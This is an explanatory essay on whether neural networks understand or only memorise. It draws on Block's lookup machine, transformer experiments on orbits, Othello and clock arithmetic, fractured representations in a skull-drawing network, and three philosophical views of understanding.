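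If a 300-bit program describes the data perfectly, the predictor's total prediction error is at most 300 bits, however much data it sees, so it must soon predict almost as well as the program. Nobody can compute this predictor exactly, but it explains why short descriptions tend to work on new data.

Two gaps separate this from a claim about real networks. First, a trained network isn't the shortest description of anything, and Llama 2's weights alone are far larger than the Wikipedia file. Second, the theory guarantees only good predictions. If two different rules predict the same data, compression gives no reason to expect the rule that produced the data.

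### A machine that only looks things up

Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), attacks the idea that good performance is enough for intelligence. His target is the view that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. He imagines a machine that works like this:

1. Programmers list every conversation that people could type in an hour. The list is enormous but finite.
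2. They keep the conversations in which every second sentence is a sensible reply.
3. When someone types sentence A, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with A and types its second sentence, B.
4. When the person answers with C, the machine finds a conversation that begins with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence.

The machine would reply sensibly to everything, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. Block compares the machine to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

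One objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block uses an estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences. An hour of conversation might contain 100 sentences, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that a definition of intelligence has to hold for every system we can coherently imagine, including ones that nobody could build. His opponents could add that an intelligent system must produce its replies without such a combinatorial explosion, but this would concede Block's point that intelligence depends on how a system works inside.

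A paper with a similar title, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, defends the behavioural view. It argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes, shows that it lacks intelligence.

### What limited capacity rules out

The table's size matters much more for real networks than for Block's argument. A model with 8 billion parameters can hold about 28.8 billion bits. If each of Block's 10¹⁵ sentences could open a conversation, the model could store one bit of reply for only about one opening in 35,000. By the person's second remark, there would be 10³⁰ possible pairs of remarks. A model that replies sensibly to most of them can't be looking up a separate answer for each.

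The calculation doesn't apply to every input, though. The inputs people type vary much less than the possible inputs, so a model could still answer many common questions from memory.

It also doesn't show what the model does instead. The model might have learned general principles, or many shortcuts that each work in a limited range of cases. Block suggests a hybrid machine, with a fairly small set of stored conversations and a "bag of tricks" like those of an early chatbot that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out keywords. Real models seem to be mixtures of some kind, since Merullo and colleagues could remove most of a model's recitation and leave its logical reasoning almost intact. Researchers have to study each ability separately to find out what it depends on.

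### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to much else. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer would likewise get from accurate predictions to a general law that explains them.

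The researchers trained a model with 109 million parameters on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated sequences. Its predictions explained more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in positions in new solar systems. They then trained it further on a few examples of a new task, predicting the gravitational force on a planet. A model that already represented masses and distances in a Newtonian way should have needed only a few examples.

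The model's force predictions were poor. Vafa and colleagues used a program that searches for formulas to find the law that best matched the predictions, and got a different law for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force depended on cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), where m₁ is a mass, and didn't depend on the distance r. In the true law, force is proportional to m₁m₂/r². When the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found the correct law every time.

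The five formulas are the search program's best summaries of inaccurate predictions, not laws of gravity contained in the network. But the experiment shows that learning to predict orbits almost perfectly gave the model little that helped it learn about forces.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the problem to how the model received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates instead, added noise during training to make the predictions more stable, and varied how many earlier positions the model took as input. They then used linear probes to look for two kinds of quantity in the model's activations.

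| Positions the model could see | Variation in forces explained | Variation in the ellipse's shape explained |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 90% | About 99.8% |
| 2 | About 99.9% | About 90% |

The model given a long history of positions seems to have fitted an ellipse and continued the curve. The model given only two positions couldn't do that as well, and represented forces instead. The model with the long history made better predictions because fitting a curve to many points is less sensitive to noise.

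This complicates the argument from compression, because the model that predicted these orbits better, and so compressed them better, represented forces less accurately. But an ellipse is a compact and correct description of one planet's orbit around a fixed sun, and predicting the training data required nothing more. The advantage of knowing the law of gravity would show only in a different task, such as predicting what happens when two planets pass close to each other.

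### A game board that serves one purpose

Vafa and colleagues found something similar with Othello, a board game in which players trap and flip each other's discs. They trained several kinds of network on lists of moves, then trained them further on small tasks with arbitrary answers that depended only on the board. A network that relied on the board position should give the same answer for two games that reach the same position. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the trained transformer scored 0.70 on this test and an untrained one scored 0.71. A second test measured whether different boards got different answers, and there the trained transformer scored 0.62 and the untrained one 0.84.

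The networks tended to confuse boards that allow the same next moves. When the researchers trained one to draw the board, it often put discs in the wrong places, but the board it drew still allowed the same legal moves as the real one.

Earlier experiments on a network called Othello-GPT had suggested a more favourable conclusion. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe how Nanda and colleagues read the state of every square from the network's activations with nearly perfect accuracy by probing for "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". When researchers changed the activations that represented a disc, the network made moves that were legal only on the altered board.

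The two sets of results come from different networks, but they are compatible. A network can represent a board and use that representation to choose moves, but still not rely on it when learning something else. Whether such a network "has a model of the board" depends on which of these abilities we mean.

### The same picture from two different networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks with practically identical outputs. Each network draws a single picture of a skull by taking a pixel's coordinates and returning that pixel's colour, so the picture shows everything the network can do. The researchers could also draw a picture for each hidden unit by recording its activation at every pixel.

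The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked, without aiming at a particular result. Kumar and colleagues made the second by giving the same arrangement of units new random weights and training it in the usual way to copy the skull.

In the Picbreeder network, units in early layers were already symmetrical, and units in later layers corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. Changing one weight could open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained copy, the hidden units formed an irregular patchwork, and the two sides of the face matched only in the final layer. Changing a weight distorted the skull in ways that made no sense.

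Kumar and colleagues call the second arrangement a fractured, entangled representation. It is fractured because separate parts of the network do work that one part could do, and entangled because a change meant for one thing affects others. They considered whether the network might only look disordered because they were examining single units, when its real features were directions across many units. The disorder remained when they looked at other directions.

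They suspect that large language models have the same problem. In one of their examples, GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three attempts, but gave 10 as the total of 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese every time. GPT-3 is from 2020, and wrong answers are only indirect evidence of what happens inside a model. A network that draws one picture is also very different from a language model.

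Two papers from 2026 suggest that the disorder isn't inevitable. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) trained transformers on artificial sequences produced by several independent processes. In one experiment, representing all combinations of the processes would take 242 dimensions, while representing the processes separately would take only 10. The paper concludes that transformers favour representing them separately.

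In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained one network to compress another's activations, and rewarded the other for making them easy to compress. A network trained this way to draw a butterfly had more regular hidden units, though its picture was almost the same. The method also helped a transformer learn division on a clock with 97 hours. The transformer learned to solve new problems in about a twelfth as many training steps as a comparison network, not counting the training of the compressing network. So internal order can affect how quickly a network learns a general rule, even when it makes no visible difference to the finished output.

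### An algorithm that researchers could check

We know in unusual detail what a network learned about clock arithmetic. Beckmann and Queloz describe how Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer on some of the possible sums on a 113-hour clock. The network soon got all its training examples right but nearly all other sums wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on new sums rose to almost 100 per cent.

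The network had learned to treat numbers as rotations. It represents a number a by the sine and cosine of an angle, 2πka/113, where k is how many times the angle goes round the circle as a goes from 0 to 113. To add two numbers, it combines their angles using a formula from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

It then gives each possible answer c a score of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which has its highest value, 1, when c is correct. With a single slow rotation the wrong answers next to the correct one score almost as well, so the network adds up scores from five different values of k. We can see why this helps by using k = 1, 20 and 45 for 55 + 71:

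| Possible answer | k = 1 | k = 20 | k = 45 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 14 | 0.998 | 0.443 | −0.802 | 0.64 |
| 19 | 0.945 | 0.925 | −0.768 | 1.10 |

Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation at different points in training. They switched off the parts that carried out the algorithm to see how well the network did from memory, then switched off everything else instead to see how well the algorithm did alone. The network memorised answers first, and the algorithm then formed gradually while those answers were still there. Accuracy on new sums jumped as the memorised answers disappeared.

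This is the best case for the argument from compression, because the network replaced a list of answers with a compact rule that covers the whole table. But the network had already memorised its training examples, so lack of room didn't force the change. In these experiments, the change depended on weight decay, which favours simpler solutions. The task also has an exact rule and a small number of possible inputs. Beckmann and Queloz cite evidence that large language models also use several rotations at once for ordinary addition, but alongside other mechanisms.

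### Proofs that nobody had written before

In 2026, AI systems solved open problems in mathematics. Their training data couldn't have contained the proofs, so the systems didn't simply retrieve them. At least in parts of mathematics, the proofs also count against one of Kumar and colleagues' concerns, that disorganised models might be clumsy at "the borderlands of human knowledge", where there is little text to learn from.

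We can learn much less from the proofs about how those systems are organised inside. Whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on how it was found, and a system can make many attempts and discard the ones that fail. It could succeed using general principles, a huge collection of overlapping techniques, or both. Some of the work may also happen in long written reasoning, where the system can check and correct earlier steps. To learn whether a model uses the same internal mechanism for related problems, researchers would have to examine it while it works on them.

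### Three views of understanding

What these cases show about understanding depends on what we think understanding is.

**Understanding as behaviour.** On this view, a system understands addition if it can add, explain its steps, notice mistakes and so on, in a wide enough range of situations. It doesn't matter where or how the network does this. Knowing where a mechanism is could still help researchers choose better tests. For example, if they found separate mechanisms for counting pencils and counting geese, they would know to test both.

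**Understanding as organised connections.** Beckmann and Queloz think understanding something means grasping how its parts are connected. They distinguish three levels. A model has conceptual understanding if it links different representations of the same thing, such as the phrase "the orange bridge in San Francisco" and a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge. It understands the state of the world if it connects concepts into facts and tracks changes, as Othello-GPT does with its board. It has principled understanding if it replaces separate facts with a rule that produces them, as in clock arithmetic.

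On this view, locating a concept in a network is only a starting point. Researchers at Anthropic first found a direction in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active for the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. They then checked that it was most active for that bridge and not for bridges in general. Finally, they fixed its activation at ten times its normal maximum, and the model described itself as the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz regard the last step as essential because it shows that the model uses the direction. In their example, an expert could detect jet streams in a climate model's numbers, but we wouldn't say that the model understands jet streams.

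They don't claim that a model understands everything in this way. The same model may use a general rule for one question and a shallow shortcut for the next, so it may make more sense to ask about one ability at a time than about the whole model.

*Minds, brains, and programs* (Searle, 1980) imagines a person who knows no Chinese but follows a rule book to write good answers to Chinese questions without understanding them. Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding. Many critics reply that the whole system of person and rules might understand Chinese even if the person doesn't. If Searle is right, though, even the most elegant algorithm inside a network is just a better rule book, and locating it can't show that the network understands. Understanding would depend on physical processes like those in brains, which the algorithm doesn't determine, since the same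 network can run on many kinds of chip.

### Why location isn't enough

Block's machine stores each conversation in its own place on the tape, so erasing that place removes that conversation and nothing else. Its knowledge is easier to locate than any neural network's, but that doesn't show that it understands more. The network that does clock arithmetic has no separate place for 55 + 71 = 13, yet it is the better candidate for understanding addition.

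We can also change where a network stores what it has learned without changing its understanding on any of the three views. If we shuffle the units in a fully connected layer, along with their connections, the network still produces the same outputs by the same steps.

The two skull networks show the reverse. They have the same layers and produce the same picture, and a map of which layers contribute to the skull might look much the same for both. They differ in whether one set of weights serves both sides of the face, and in whether a small change produces another plausible skull. These differences in structure and use matter directly to someone who thinks of understanding as organised connections. They matter indirectly to someone who cares only about behaviour, because they help to predict what the network could learn to draw next.
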